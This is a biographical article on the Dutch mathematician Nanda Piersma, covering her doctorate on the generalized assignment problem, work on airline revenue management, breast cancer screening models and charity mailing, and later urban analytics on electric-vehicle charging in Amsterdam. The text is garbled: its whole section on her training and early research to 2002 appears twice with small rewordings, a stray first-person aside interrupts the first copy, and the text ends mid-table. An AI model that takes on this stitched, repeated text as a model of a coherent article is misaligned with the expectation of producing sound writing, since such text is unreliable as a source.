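# Nanda Piersma: a career from operations research to responsible AI

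## Training and early research in operations research, to 2002

Nanda Piersma (born in Amsterdam in 1963) is a Dutch mathematician who leads applied research on artificial intelligence at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and sits on the Social and Economic Council, which advises the Dutch government. She began her career with theorems on optimisation under uncertainty and came to the debate about AI through work on city data and the design of IT systems.

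Piersma's first field was operations research (*besliskunde* in Dutch), which uses mathematics to find the best decision under constraints, for example when assigning staff to shifts. She now works at the Hogeschool van Amsterdam (HvA), which offers professional education and practice-based research. A lector there heads a research group, and English-language pages often translate the title as "professor".

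### Studies and doctorate

Piersma studied mathematics at the University of Amsterdam. She told the newspaper Het Parool in January 2020, in the interview *Wiskundige Nanda Piersma*, that this had hardly been a choice, since she was good at it. Sixty students started and fifteen graduated. For fun, the students worked out whether a telephone number was the sum of two squares, or played three-dimensional chess in their heads.

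Piersma was drawn towards applications by a syllabus of practical problems, eighty pages that a professor of operations research had written out by hand. The problems included finding the best height for a dike and the quickest way from A to B, and she liked that this was real mathematics and also useful. She became the professor's student assistant in her third year and later took her doctorate with him. She did not name him in the interview, but he must be Gijsbert de Leve, her Amsterdam supervisor. According to *N. Piersma, 1963*, her entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of academics, she received the doctorate on 25 June 1993 for the thesis "Combinatorial optimization and empirical processes". Her second supervisor was J. Michael Steele of the University of Pennsylvania.

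Sources differ on the subject of the degree. Her staff page at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA), *dr. N. Piersma (Nanda)*, lists it as a PhD in econometrics, while the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Nanda Piersma* places her and both supervisors in a family tree of mathematicians. Both labels are defensible, since the Faculty of Economics and Econometrics awarded the doctorate but the register's keywords for the thesis are mathematical: statistics, combinatorics, probability theory and optimisation.

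### The assignment problem

Combinatorial optimisation means picking the best option from a finite but usually enormous set of combinations. Romero Morales (2000), in a doctoral thesis that builds on Piersma's work, notes that her own thesis applied probability to several classical problems of this kind. A good example is the generalized assignment problem, on which she later published with the mathematician Edwin Romeijn. There are workers i and tasks j. Giving task j to worker i costs cᵢⱼ and takes aᵢⱼ hours, and worker i has bᵢ hours available. The variable xᵢⱼ equals 1 if worker i gets task j, and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

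minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every task j (each task goes to exactly one worker)

and Σⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ bᵢ for every worker i (nobody exceeds their hours).

For example, a roster might have three shifts and two nurses, Anna with 8 hours available and Bram with 6. The costs measure how much each nurse dislikes each shift.

| Shift | Hours | Cost for Anna | Cost for Bram |
|---|---|---|---|
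| Early | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Late | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Night | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Anna minds every shift less than Bram does, but the three shifts take 12 hours and she has only 8. Only two of the eight possible rosters fit. A planner who starts with the lowest entry gives Anna the early shift, which leaves her too few hours for the late one. Anna then works early and night and Bram works late, for a total of 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. The better roster gives Bram the early shift and Anna the other two, for a total of 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

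If Anna and Bram instead have 6 hours each, their total of 12 hours still equals the work to be done, but no roster exists because no combination of shifts adds up to six. Checking every case is easy in this example, but with ten workers and thirty shifts there are 10³⁰ cases. Even deciding whether any roster fits is NP-complete, so no known method settles every instance in a time that grows only as a power of its size. Cattrysse and van Wassenhove observed in an Erasmus University report, *A Survey of Algorithms for the Generalized Assignment Problem*, that researchers had tried just about every mathematical programming technique on the problem.

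### What probability adds

A probabilistic analysis studies what is typical of large random rosters rather than any single roster. In *A probabilistic feasibility and value analysis of the generalized assignment problem*, Romeijn and Piersma (2000) asked when such instances have a solution and how the lowest cost behaves. (Romijn and Piersma (1996) is a working paper with the same title.) They drew the costs and hours of each task at random, independently of the other tasks and from the same distribution. They set worker i's total hours to βᵢ times the number of tasks, so that capacity grew with the work, and then let the number of tasks go to infinity.

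Romero Morales, who extended the result to a wider class of problems, explains the argument. It first replaces the question of whether a roster exists with a number, the largest amount of time that every worker could have left over once every task is assigned. If that number is negative, there is no roster. The argument then allows workers to share a task, which gives a linear programme that a computer can solve quickly. Its answer is close to the true one because the best solution splits at most as many tasks as there are workers. For two nurses and shifts of at most five hours, the two answers differ by at most ten hours, however many shifts there are.

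The empirical processes of her thesis title come in at the last step. Put a price λᵢ on an hour of each worker's time, let the prices add up to one, and send each task to the worker who is cheapest for it at those prices. For any single set of prices, the law of large numbers guarantees that the average cost per task settles near its expected value. The proof needs this for all sets of prices at once, and empirical process theory, which deals with averages over whole families of functions, provides it. Everything then depends on the sign of one quantity:

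Δ = min over λ of [ Σᵢ λᵢβᵢ − E(minᵢ λᵢaᵢ) ]

where aᵢ is the random number of hours that a task takes worker i and E denotes the expected value. As the number of tasks grows, the problem is feasible with probability one if Δ is positive and infeasible with probability one if Δ is negative.

Δ is generally hard to compute, which limits the theorem's practical use. Romeijn and Piersma found an explicit condition only for tasks that take the same time whoever does them. In that case, the hours available per task, summed over the workers, must exceed the average length of a task. For example, if shifts of three, four and five hours are equally likely, two nurses with 2.1 hours each per shift will almost surely be able to cover a very large roster, but two with 1.9 hours each almost surely will not. The impossible roster above, with six hours per nurse for three shifts, is exactly on the boundary,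 where the theorem does not determine whether a roster is feasible.

Such a condition can help in testing software. Researchers test algorithms on random instances, and unless they know when those instances are feasible, they may have to generate and discard many of them. A later article, *Generating Experimental Data for the Generalized Assignment Problem*, used a feasibility condition of the same kind to examine the random generators then in use.

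In *Parallel machine scheduling*, Piersma and Romeijn (1996) showed that the shortest time in which a set of machines can finish n jobs of random length almost surely grows as θn. They could write down the constant θ in several cases. With two identical machines and jobs averaging four hours, θ is 2, so a manager can estimate, without solving the scheduling problem, that a thousand jobs will take roughly two thousand hours.

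### Erasmus University

After her doctorate, Piersma became an assistant professor at the Econometric Institute of Erasmus University in Rotterdam. She lectured there on deep learning and neural networks in the 1990s, according to *Zicht op artificiële intelligentie (AI)* (2025), an issue of the magazine of the Social and Economic Council (SER). "Deep learning" only became a common term later, so it may be a modern label for a course on neural networks. Her mathematical papers were still about optimisation. The MaRDI portal's incomplete list of her publications, *Nanda Piersma*, has eight items from 1996 to 2004, and none of the six listed with titles is about neural networks.

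The last three apply the mathematics to an airline, a cancer screening programme and a charity. They appeared between 2002 and 2004, around and after her 2002 move to the HvA, but their working papers date from 1999 and 2000.

#### Airline seats

Airlines hold back seats for business travellers, who book late and pay more. A simple model for deciding how many seats to hold replaces the uncertain demand for each ticket type with its average. A more careful model uses the whole probability distribution and maximises the expected value of Σ f·min(x, D), where f is the fare, x the number of seats set aside and D the demand. In 1992 E. L. Williamson found in simulations that the simple model often produced more revenue. In *Mathematical programming for network revenue management revisited* (2002), De Boer, Freling and Piersma set out to explain why.

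They traced it to a booking rule that both models leave out. The models divide the plane into separate blocks of seats, one for each ticket type, but no airline turns away a full-fare passenger while discount seats are empty. Airlines "nest" the classes, so better-paying passengers can also take seats from the cheaper blocks. Nesting largely removes the need for the extra seats that the careful model holds back in case business demand is high.

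The working paper *Stochastic Programming for Multiple-Leg Network Revenue Management* (de Boer, Freling and Piersma, 1999) compares the simple and careful models on a flight with 130 seats, a discount fare of 100, and an average of 50 full-fare customers with a standard deviation of 20. If the full fare is 130, the best policy protects about 35 seats, while the simple model protects 50 and loses 1.7% of the best possible revenue, and the careful model protects 48 and loses 1.0%. If the full fare is 180, the simple model does better. The best policy then protects 47 seats, while the simple model still protects 50 and loses 0.1%, and the careful model protects 54 and loses 0.6%. On a simulated flight of three legs with 200 seats each, the simple model earned 75,983 and the careful model 74,726.

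That advantage shrank to about half a percent when the airline recalculated its limits twice during the booking period. De Boer and colleagues could construct a case in which the careful model performed better, with fares close together and very uncertain discount demand, but they did not consider it representative of airlines. These results come from small simulated examples. Their demand model fitted bookings from a large European carrier well, though the data covered only accepted requests. Piersma stayed with the subject until the end of her Rotterdam period. *Airline Revenue Management* (Pak and Piersma, 2002), a report from January of that year, surveyed two decades of solution methods.

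#### Breast cancer screening

The second paper is about fitting a model to data. Health researchers evaluate screening programmes by microsimulation, in which a computer generates the life histories of many fictitious women, some of whom develop a tumour, and counts how many cancers the screening catches. Some inputs can't be observed directly, such as how long a tumour is detectable before it causes symptoms or how often the test misses one, so researchers have to find the values that best reproduce the results of a real trial. Each guess normally requires a new simulation, and because the results vary by chance, it is hard to tell whether one guess is better than another.

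*Estimating Parameters of a Microsimulation Model for Breast Cancer Screening* (Tan, van Oortmarssen and Piersma, 2003) tested the score function method as a way round this problem. The researcher runs one large simulation with provisional values, then tries other values by reweighting the same life histories. Suppose the simulation assumed that the detectable phase ends at a rate of λ₀ = 0.6 a year (1.67 years on average), and the researcher wants to try λ = 0.4 (2.5 years). A history with a detectable phase of y years then gets the weight (λ/λ₀)·exp((λ₀ − λ)y). A history with a three-year phase counts 1.21 times and one with a six-month phase 0.74 times, because long phases are more common at the lower rate. Reusing the histories avoids fresh random noise at each step, so the fit becomes a smooth function of the parameters and standard optimisation methods can handle it.

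They used data from the first randomised trial of breast cancer screening, which began in New York in 1963 with about 62,000 women. Doctors found 55 cancers at the first screening of 20,166 women, and another 13 came to light in the following year among women who had tested negative. The researchers chose a model simple enough to solve exactly, so that they knew the right answer. In the working paper, Tan, van Oortmarssen and Piersma (2000) report exact values of 0.614 for λ and 0.129 for the share of tumours that the test misses. With 100,000 simulated histories and a poor starting guess, the new method's estimates averaged 0.612 and 0.131. Its mean error was one hundredth that of the standard Nelder–Mead method, a popular search procedure that treats the simulation as a black box. The comparison slightly favours the new method, which used more than twice as many function evaluations, but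 an improved Nelder–Mead with more evaluations still had an error 25 times as large.

The method also produces a confidence region with little extra work. The region for the trial data was wide, and included tests that missed up to 45% of detectable cancers and average detectable phases from 1.17 to 3.17 years. The method's main restriction is that life histories must be independent of one another, which rules out models of infectious disease.

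#### Letters to donors

Before each mailing, charities usually select the donors who are likely to respond. Piersma and Jonker (2004), in *Determining the optimal direct mailing frequency*, asked how many letters a year each donor should get if the charity cares about the long run. They used a Markov decision model, in which the future depends only on the present state and the action chosen. A donor's state consists of the number of letters received, the amount given and the number of responses over the past year. With at most four letters a year and five brackets for the amount, there are 55 states. The charity chooses how many letters to send in each state, and Piersma and Jonker estimated from the data the probability of moving from that state to any other.

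The working paper *Determining the Direct Mailing Frequency with Dynamic Stochastic Programming* (Piersma and Jonker, 2000) uses data from 1994 to 1999 on about 600,000 donors to a large Dutch health charity, which Piersma and Jonker could not name. It compares the charity's own mailing practice with two optimised policies. One maximises future revenue, discounted by a factor of 0.8 a year. The other gives heavy weight to the donor states that the charity prefers, in which donors give generously and answer most of the letters they receive.

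| Policy (long-run yearly average per donor) | Letters | Responses | Net revenue, guilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's own | 3.31 | 0.89 | 20.56 |
| Preferred states | 2.43 | 1.05 | 49.08 |
| Discounted revenue | 2.60 | 1.08 | 49.27 |

On these figures, sending fewer letters would bring in more than twice the money. Under the optimised policies, donors in more than half of the states receive no more letters, including some who had answered every letter but given small sums.

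I would not take the doubling at face value, and neither should a charity: nobody tried the policies on actual donors.

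## Training and early research in operations research, to 2002

Nanda Piersma (born in Amsterdam in 1963) is a Dutch mathematician who leads applied research on artificial intelligence at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and sits on the Social and Economic Council (SER), which advises the Dutch government. She began her career with theorems on optimisation under uncertainty and came to the debate about AI through work on city data and the design of IT systems.

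Piersma's first field was operations research (*besliskunde* in Dutch), the mathematics of making the best decision under constraints, such as who should work which shift. She now works at the Hogeschool van Amsterdam (HvA), which offers professional education and practice-based research. A lector heads a research group there, and English-language pages often translate the title as "professor".

### Studies and doctorate

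Piersma studied mathematics at the University of Amsterdam. In *Wiskundige Nanda Piersma*, a January 2020 interview with the newspaper Het Parool, she said it was hardly a choice because she was simply good at it. Of the sixty students who started, fifteen graduated. For fun, the students worked out whether a telephone number was the sum of two squares, or played three-dimensional chess in their heads.

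A professor of operations research drew Piersma towards applications with a syllabus of practical problems, eighty handwritten pages that included finding the best height for a dike and the quickest way from A to B. She liked that this was real mathematics and also useful. She became his student assistant in her third year and later took her doctorate with him. She did not name him in the interview, but he must be Gijsbert de Leve, her Amsterdam supervisor. According to *N. Piersma, 1963*, her entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of academics, she received the doctorate on 25 June 1993 for the thesis "Combinatorial optimization and empirical processes". Her second supervisor was J. Michael Steele of the University of Pennsylvania.

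Sources disagree about the subject of the degree. Her staff page at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA), *dr. N. Piersma (Nanda)*, lists a PhD in econometrics, while the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Nanda Piersma* places her and both supervisors in a family tree of mathematicians. Both labels are defensible, because the Faculty of Economics and Econometrics awarded the doctorate but the register's keywords for the thesis are mathematical (statistics, combinatorics, probability theory and optimisation).

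### The assignment problem

Combinatorial optimisation means picking the best option from a finite but usually enormous set of combinations. Romero Morales (2000), in a doctoral thesis that builds on Piersma's work, notes that her own thesis applied probability to several classical problems of this kind. A good example is the generalized assignment problem, on which she later published with the mathematician Edwin Romeijn. There are workers i and tasks j. Giving task j to worker i costs cᵢⱼ and takes aᵢⱼ hours, and worker i has bᵢ hours available. The variable xᵢⱼ equals 1 if worker i gets task j, and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

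minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every task j (each task goes to exactly one worker)

and Σⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ bᵢ for every worker i (nobody exceeds their hours).

For example, a roster might have three shifts and two nurses, Anna with 8 hours available and Bram with 6. The costs measure how much each nurse dislikes each shift.

| Shift | Hours | Cost for Anna | Cost for Bram |
|---|---|---|---|
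| Early | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Late | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Night | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Anna minds every shift less than Bram does, but the three shifts take 12 hours and she has only 8. Of the eight possible rosters, only two fit the available hours. A planner who starts with the lowest entry gives Anna the early shift. She then has no room for the late shift, so she takes the night shift and Bram takes the late one, for a total of 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. The better roster gives Bram the early shift and Anna the other two, for a total of 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

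Suppose instead that Anna and Bram have 6 hours each. Their 12 hours still equal the total length of the shifts, but no roster exists, because no combination of shifts adds up to six. Checking every case is easy here, but with ten workers and thirty shifts there are 10³⁰ cases. Even deciding whether any roster fits is NP-complete, so no known method settles every instance in a time that grows only as a power of its size. In their Erasmus University report *A Survey of Algorithms for the Generalized Assignment Problem*, Cattrysse and van Wassenhove observed that researchers had tried just about every mathematical programming technique on the problem.

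### What probability adds

Romeijn and Piersma (2000), in *A probabilistic feasibility and value analysis of the generalized assignment problem*, studied what is typical of large random rosters rather than a single one. They asked when such instances have a solution and how the best cost behaves. They drew each task's costs and hours at random, independently of the other tasks and from the same distribution. They set worker i's capacity to βᵢ hours times the number of tasks, then let that number go to infinity. An earlier working paper has the same title (Romijn and Piersma, 1996).

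Romero Morales, who extended the result to a wider class of problems, explains the argument. It first replaces the question of whether a roster exists with a number, the largest amount of time that every worker could have left over once all the tasks are assigned. If that number is negative, there is no roster. The argument then allows workers to share tasks, which gives a linear programme that a computer can solve quickly. Its answer is close to the true one because the best solution splits at most as many tasks as there are workers. For two nurses and shifts of at most five hours, the two answers differ by at most ten hours, however many shifts there are.

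The empirical processes of her thesis title come in at the last step. Put a price λᵢ on an hour of each worker's time, let the prices add up to one, and send each task to the worker who is cheapest for it at those prices. For any single set of prices, the law of large numbers guarantees that the average cost per task settles near its expected value. The proof needs this for all sets of prices at once, and empirical process theory, which deals with averages over whole families of functions, provides it. Everything then depends on the sign of one quantity:

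Δ = min over λ of [ Σᵢ λᵢβᵢ − E(minᵢ λᵢaᵢ) ]

where aᵢ is the random number of hours that a task takes worker i and E denotes the expected value. As the number of tasks grows, the problem is feasible with probability one if Δ is positive and infeasible with probability one if Δ is negative.

In general Δ is hard to compute, which limits the practical use of the theorem. Romeijn and Piersma found an explicit condition only for tasks that take the same time whoever does them. For these tasks, the hours available per task, summed over the workers, must exceed the average length of a task, as a planner would guess. If shifts of three, four and five hours are equally likely, two nurses with 2.1 hours each per shift will almost surely be able to cover a very large roster, and two with 1.9 hours will not. The impossible roster above, with six hours each for three shifts, is exactly on the boundary,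 which the theorem does not cover.

Such a condition can help researchers test algorithms on random instances. Unless they know when those instances are feasible, they may have to generate and discard many of them. A later article, *Generating Experimental Data for the Generalized Assignment Problem*, used a similar feasibility condition to examine the random generators then in use.

In a related paper, *Parallel machine scheduling*, Piersma and Romeijn (1996) studied how soon a set of machines can finish n jobs of random length. They showed that the shortest finishing time almost surely grows as θn, where θ is a constant they gave explicitly in several cases. A manager can use this to estimate that time without solving the scheduling problem. With two identical machines and jobs averaging four hours, for example, θ is 2, so a thousand jobs take roughly two thousand hours.

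### Applied work at Erasmus University

After her doctorate, Piersma became an assistant professor at the Econometric Institute of Erasmus University in Rotterdam. She lectured there on deep learning and neural networks in the 1990s, according to *Zicht op artificiële intelligentie (AI)* (2025), an issue of the SER's magazine. "Deep learning" only became a common term later, so it may be a modern label for a course on neural networks. Her mathematical papers were on optimisation. The MaRDI portal's incomplete list, *Nanda Piersma*, has eight items from 1996 to 2004, and none of the six with a title there is about neural networks.

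The last three papers apply the mathematics to airlines, cancer screening and a charity. They appeared between 2002, the year she moved to the HvA, and 2004, but are based on working papers from 1999 and 2000.

Airlines reserve seats for business travellers, who book late and pay more. A simple model for deciding how many seats to reserve replaces the uncertain demand for each ticket type with its average. A more careful model uses the whole probability distribution and maximises the expected value of Σ f·min(x, D), where f is the fare, x the number of seats reserved and D the demand for each ticket type. In 1992, E. L. Williamson found in simulations that the simple model often produced more revenue. De Boer, Freling and Piersma set out to explain why in *Mathematical programming for network revenue management revisited* (2002).

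They traced it to a booking rule that both models leave out. The models divide the plane into separate blocks of seats, one for each ticket type. Airlines "nest" the classes, so that better-paying passengers may also take seats from the cheaper blocks, because it makes no sense to turn away a full-fare passenger while discount seats are empty. Nesting largely removes the need for the extra seats that the careful model holds back in case business demand turns out high.

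The working paper *Stochastic Programming for Multiple-Leg Network Revenue Management* (De Boer, Freling and Piersma, 1999) compares the simple and careful models on one flight with 130 seats, a discount fare of 100, and an average of 50 full-fare customers with a standard deviation of 20. At a full fare of 130, the best policy reserves about 35 seats for full-fare customers. The simple model reserves 50 and loses 1.7% of the best possible revenue, while the careful model reserves 48 and loses 1.0%. At a full fare of 180, the simple model does better. The best policy then reserves 47 seats, the simple model still reserves 50 and loses 0.1%, and the careful model reserves 54 and loses 0.6%. On a simulated flight of three legs with 200 seats each, the simple model earned 75,983 and the careful one 74,726.

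That advantage shrank to about half a percent when the airline recalculated its limits twice during the booking period. De Boer and colleagues constructed a case in which the careful model did better, with fares close together and very uncertain discount demand, but they did not consider it representative of airlines. These results come from small simulated examples. They also checked their demand model against bookings from a large European carrier. It fitted well, but the data covered only accepted requests. Piersma continued to work on the subject until the end of her Rotterdam period. The report *Airline Revenue Management* (Pak and Piersma, January 2002) surveyed two decades of solution methods.

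The screening paper is about fitting a simulation model to trial data. Health researchers evaluate screening programmes by microsimulation, in which a computer generates the life histories of many fictitious women, some of whom develop a tumour, and counts the cancers that screening catches. Some inputs cannot be observed directly, such as how long a tumour is detectable before it causes symptoms, or how often the test misses one, so researchers have to find the values that best reproduce the results of a real trial. Each guess normally requires a new simulation, and because every simulation involves chance, it is hard to tell whether a closer match comes from a better guess or from luck.

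In *Estimating Parameters of a Microsimulation Model for Breast Cancer Screening*, Tan, van Oortmarssen and Piersma (2003) tested the score function method, which needs only one large simulation, run with provisional values. To try other values, the researcher keeps the same life histories and changes how much each one counts. Suppose the simulation assumed that the detectable phase ends at a rate λ₀ = 0.6 a year (1.67 years on average), and the researcher wants to try λ = 0.4 (2.5 years). A history with a detectable phase of y years then gets the weight (λ/λ₀)·exp((λ₀ − λ)y). A history with a three-year phase counts 1.21 times and one with a six-month phase 0.74 times, because long phases are more common at the lower rate. Since no fresh noise enters at each step, the fit is a smooth function of the parameters, and standard optimisation methods can handle it.

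The data came from the first randomised trial of breast cancer screening, which began in New York in 1963 with about 62,000 women. The first screening, of 20,166 women, found 55 cancers, and another 13 were found in the following year among women who had tested negative. The researchers chose a model simple enough to solve exactly, so that they knew the right answer. In the working paper, Tan, van Oortmarssen and Piersma (2000) report exact values of 0.614 for λ and 0.129 for the share of tumours that the test misses. With 100,000 simulated histories and a poor starting guess, the method gave 0.612 and 0.131 on average. Its mean error was a hundredth of that of standard Nelder–Mead, a popular search procedure that treats the simulation as a black box. It used more than twice as many function evaluations, but an improved Nelder–Mead with more evaluations still had an error 25 times as large.

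The method also yields a confidence region with little extra effort. The region was wide in this case, as the trial data were compatible with a test that missed up to 45% of detectable cancers and with an average detectable phase of 1.17 to 3.17 years. The method's main restriction is that life histories must be independent of one another, which rules out models of infectious disease.

Charities usually decide who should receive each mailing based on who is likely to respond. Piersma and Jonker (2004), in *Determining the optimal direct mailing frequency*, asked how many letters a year a charity should send each donor if it cares about the long run. They used a Markov decision model, in which the future depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A donor's state consists of the number of letters received, the number of responses and the amount given in the past year. With at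 most four letters a year and five brackets for the amount, there are 55 states. The charity chooses a number of letters for each state, and past data supply the probability of moving from that state to any other.

In *Determining the Direct Mailing Frequency with Dynamic Stochastic Programming*, Piersma and Jonker (2000) used data from a large Dutch health charity, which they could not name, on about 600,000 donors from 1994 to 1999. They compared the charity's own practice with two optimised policies. One maximises future revenue, discounted by a factor of 0.8 a year. The other gives heavy weight to the states a charity would prefer, in which donors give generously and answer most of the letters they receive.

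| Policy (long-run yearly average per donor) | Letters | Responses | Net revenue, guilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's own | 3.31 | 0.89 | 20.56 |
| Preferred states | 2.43 | 1.05 | 49.08 |
| Discounted revenue | 2.60 | 1.08 | 49.27 |

On these figures, sending fewer letters would bring in more than twice as much money. The optimised policies end mailings to donors in more than half the states, including some who had answered every letter, but only with small sums. When Piersma and Jonker added rented addresses of potential donors, the two policies still brought in 48.11 and 45.27 guilders.

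However, the doubling is a projection from estimated probabilities, and nobody had tried the policies on actual donors. It also assumes that donors in the same state would react alike to an extra letter. If the charity had sent some of them more letters for reasons the 55 states do not capture, the estimates would partly reflect that choice. Piersma and Jonker wrote of "very large improvements" in 2000 and "substantial improvements" in the published abstract.

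## From teaching data science to urban analytics, 2002 to 2020

Piersma joined the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) in 2002 as a programme manager. According to the biography in her inaugural lecture, *Through the Clouds* (Piersma, 2018), she ran the bachelor's programmes in applied mathematics, computer science, international business management, logistics engineering and logistics management. She also helped to found KennisDC Logistiek, a logistics initiative with companies and academics. Little else is on record for 2002 to 2014. The biography gives no dates for the programmes, and the publication list on her HvA staff page goes back only to 2016.

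In 2014 she returned to research. She became the senior lecturer-researcher in charge of the data science specialisation in applied mathematics, and started a small team called Urban Analytics within the HvA's research programme on urban technology. Early on, she and her colleagues analysed match data from the top two Dutch football divisions, measured how hot bedrooms became during heatwaves, and studied deliveries to shops in the Dapperbuurt, a neighbourhood in eastern Amsterdam.

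Her teaching grew from the specialisation into a thesis lab and then a twenty-week minor in big data, open to all the HvA's bachelor students. Students on the minor studied the toilets at the Amsterdam Arena football stadium. They started with decisions that someone could change, such as when to send cleaners or how to direct fans to a free toilet, and then worked out what they needed to measure. Piersma wanted every data project to follow this order, with no data collected until the goal and the use of the data were clear.

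She also thought data science moved too fast for an ordinary curriculum, which would be out of date by the time teachers had revised it. In April 2018 she won a €100,000 Comenius fellowship for educational innovation, as Business Intelligence Analytics reported in *City Brain kan helpen stedelijke vraagstukken op te lossen* (2018). She planned to spend the money on a "Big Data Station", where students, lecturers and researchers would work on problems from companies and public bodies.

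### The lectorate and CWI

Piersma became lector in urban analytics in September 2017. CWI's *Nanda Piersma appointed Professor by Special Appointment in Urban Analytics*, dated 7 June 2017, announces a four-year appointment from 1 September, and her staff page gives the same month. Het Parool's *Wiskundige Nanda Piersma* gives 2018, perhaps because she gave her inaugural lecture on 17 April that year.

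In this joint post, Piersma spent half her time at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. Regieorgaan SIA, the national body for practice-oriented research, paid part of the costs. Piersma worked on direct applications at the HvA and went to CWI, where she belonged to the Intelligent and Autonomous Systems group, for models and algorithms that needed more fundamental research. The HvA could then build prototypes around those algorithms.

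Her lecture illustrates the division of labour with late deliveries in a shopping district. A transport company wants a better schedule, so an applied project estimates driving times from past trips and feeds them into a planning model. A more academic project looks for the causes of the delays, or simulates how vans, tourists and commuters get in each other's way. The simulation might show the city how to change the street to help everyone, not just the one company that uses the schedule.

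Piersma uses "urban analytics" to mean applying data and mathematical models to the problems of a city and its organisations. It continued her earlier work, because many of these problems still involved dividing something scarce under uncertainty. In rubbish collection, for example, the city has a limited number of lorries and does not know exactly how full its underground containers are, so a route-planning model uses forecasts of their fill levels. The main change was that the city could supply records of what people actually did, whereas in Rotterdam she had often started from an assumed probability distribution.

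### Predicting where drivers charge

Her group's richest records came from electric cars. Amsterdam residents who bought an electric car could apply for a charging station if there was none within 200 metres of their home, but finding a suitable place took time. Steenbrink, Dugundji and van der Mei, three of her CWI colleagues, explained in the magazine ERCIM News that a forecast would let the city start looking before anyone applied. Piersma co-wrote a conference paper on the problem, *A prediction model for the demand of charging stations for electric vehicles* (Steenbrink, Jochemsen and colleagues, 2016), and a larger study, *Predicting Electric Vehicle Charging Demand using Mixed Generalized Extreme Value Models* (Berkelmans, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2018).

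The 2018 study treats every charging session as a choice of one neighbourhood over all the others. Neighbourhood i has a utility Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ for the driver. Vᵢ is a weighted sum of known characteristics, such as average income and the number of homes and cars, and εᵢ stands for everything the data miss. The driver picks the neighbourhood with the highest utility. If the εᵢ are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing i is

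Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

This formula can mislead planners because it ignores whether neighbourhoods are next door or across town from each other. Suppose drivers split equally between neighbourhoods A and C, and the city opens equally attractive stations in B, which is in the same district as A. The formula predicts that B will draw equally from both, leaving each neighbourhood with 33% of drivers. In reality, B should mostly attract drivers who now use A.

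Berkelmans and her colleagues therefore grouped neighbourhoods by district in a "nested" model. The probability of choosing district m is then proportional to

(Σⱼ exp(μₘVⱼ))^(1/μₘ)

where the sum runs over the neighbourhoods in that district and μₘ measures how readily drivers swap one of them for another. With μ = 2 for the district of A and B, A falls from 50% to 29% and C only to 41%. This is a realistic value for some of the city, since the estimate for regular drivers in Amsterdam South-East was 1.96. A further refinement let neighbourhoods on a boundary belong partly to two districts, but it hardly improved the fit.

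The data covered 1.2 million sessions from 2014 to 2016. McFadden's adjusted ρ² measures goodness of fit and is 0 for a model that does no better than chance. Berkelmans and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that about 0.1 is good and 0.2 to 0.4 is excellent.

| Users | Sessions | Fit with neighbourhood data only | Fit with charging history added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular drivers | 958,696 | 0.065 | 0.567 |
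| Taxis | 41,501 | 0.165 | 0.662 |
| Shared cars | 192,843 | 0.073 | not applicable |

A car's charging history is the number of times it charged in each neighbourhood during the previous month. Based on the reported likelihoods, including this history raised the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the neighbourhood a regular driver actually chose from 1.5% to 14%. Shared cars have no useful history, because a different person drives them each time.

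So the model mostly predicts that drivers will keep charging where they charged before. That helps forecast next year's load at existing stations, but it is less useful for the city's original question of where to put new ones, because new drivers have no charging history. Berkelmans and colleagues wrote that the other characteristics still predict reasonably well for new cars. This is fair for taxis, but the value for regular drivers, 0.065, is below their own threshold for a good fit.

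They did not use the number of stations in a neighbourhood as a predictor for regular drivers, because residents could apply for stations and demand had therefore partly created the supply.

The model forecasts where cars will charge over a year, not at what hour. It accounts for time of day only through the type of driver. Residents charge mainly at night, commuters during working hours, and visitors occasionally. The researchers built a separate model for each group, with a fit of 0.664 for residents, 0.399 for commuters and 0.235 for visitors. Piersma explained in her lecture that a weighted combination of such models gives the total demand in a neighbourhood.

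### Slowing the chargers at dinner time

Many electric cars charge at the same time, a problem that knowing where they charge does not solve. A charging station can draw up to 17 kilowatts, while an average Dutch household uses about one, and drivers tend to plug in when they get home, which is also when households use the most electricity. *Impact of Smart Charging for Consumers in a Real World Pilot* (Bons, Buatois and colleagues, 2020) describes Flexpower, an Amsterdam pilot that tested smart charging as a simple remedy. Piersma advised on the design of the experiment and helped to interpret the results.

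The pilot changed the current at 39 public stations on a fixed timetable. The researchers compared these stations with 52 ordinary ones on weekdays between January and September 2018.

| Time | Limit at pilot stations (amperes per phase) | Limit at ordinary stations |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00–08:30 | 20 | 25 |
| 17:00–20:00 | 6 | 25 |
| Rest of the day | 35 | 25 |

Drivers got faster charging for most of the day in return for slow charging in the evening. This trade-off resembles the airline problem Piersma had studied in Rotterdam, with grid capacity in place of seats and households in place of business travellers. However, the charging timetable was fixed in advance, not optimised by a model.

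Whether a driver gained or lost depended on the car. Many plug-in hybrids charge on one phase at no more than 16 amperes, or 3.7 kilowatts. In theory, such a car gets 7.4 kilowatt-hours at an ordinary station between 18:00 and 20:00 but only 2.8 at a pilot station, and it cannot use the higher current that pilot stations offer at other times. A car that accepts 32 amperes on one phase gets 14.7 kilowatt-hours at a pilot station in two hours around noon, compared with 7.4 at an ordinary station, where each socket has a 16-ampere fuse. Either car will be full by morning if it stays plugged in overnight.

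Bons and colleagues counted a session as unaffected if the car finished charging. For the other sessions, they compared the distribution of average charging power between the two groups of stations.

| Charging type, with an example | Unfinished sessions with less energy | Unfinished sessions with more energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 phase, 16 A (Mitsubishi Outlander hybrid) | 9% | 1% |
| 1 phase, 32 A (Hyundai Ioniq) | 7% | 47% |
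| 2 phases, 16 A (Volkswagen e-Golf) | 64% | 1% |
| 3 phases, 16 A (BMW i3) | 13% | 25% |
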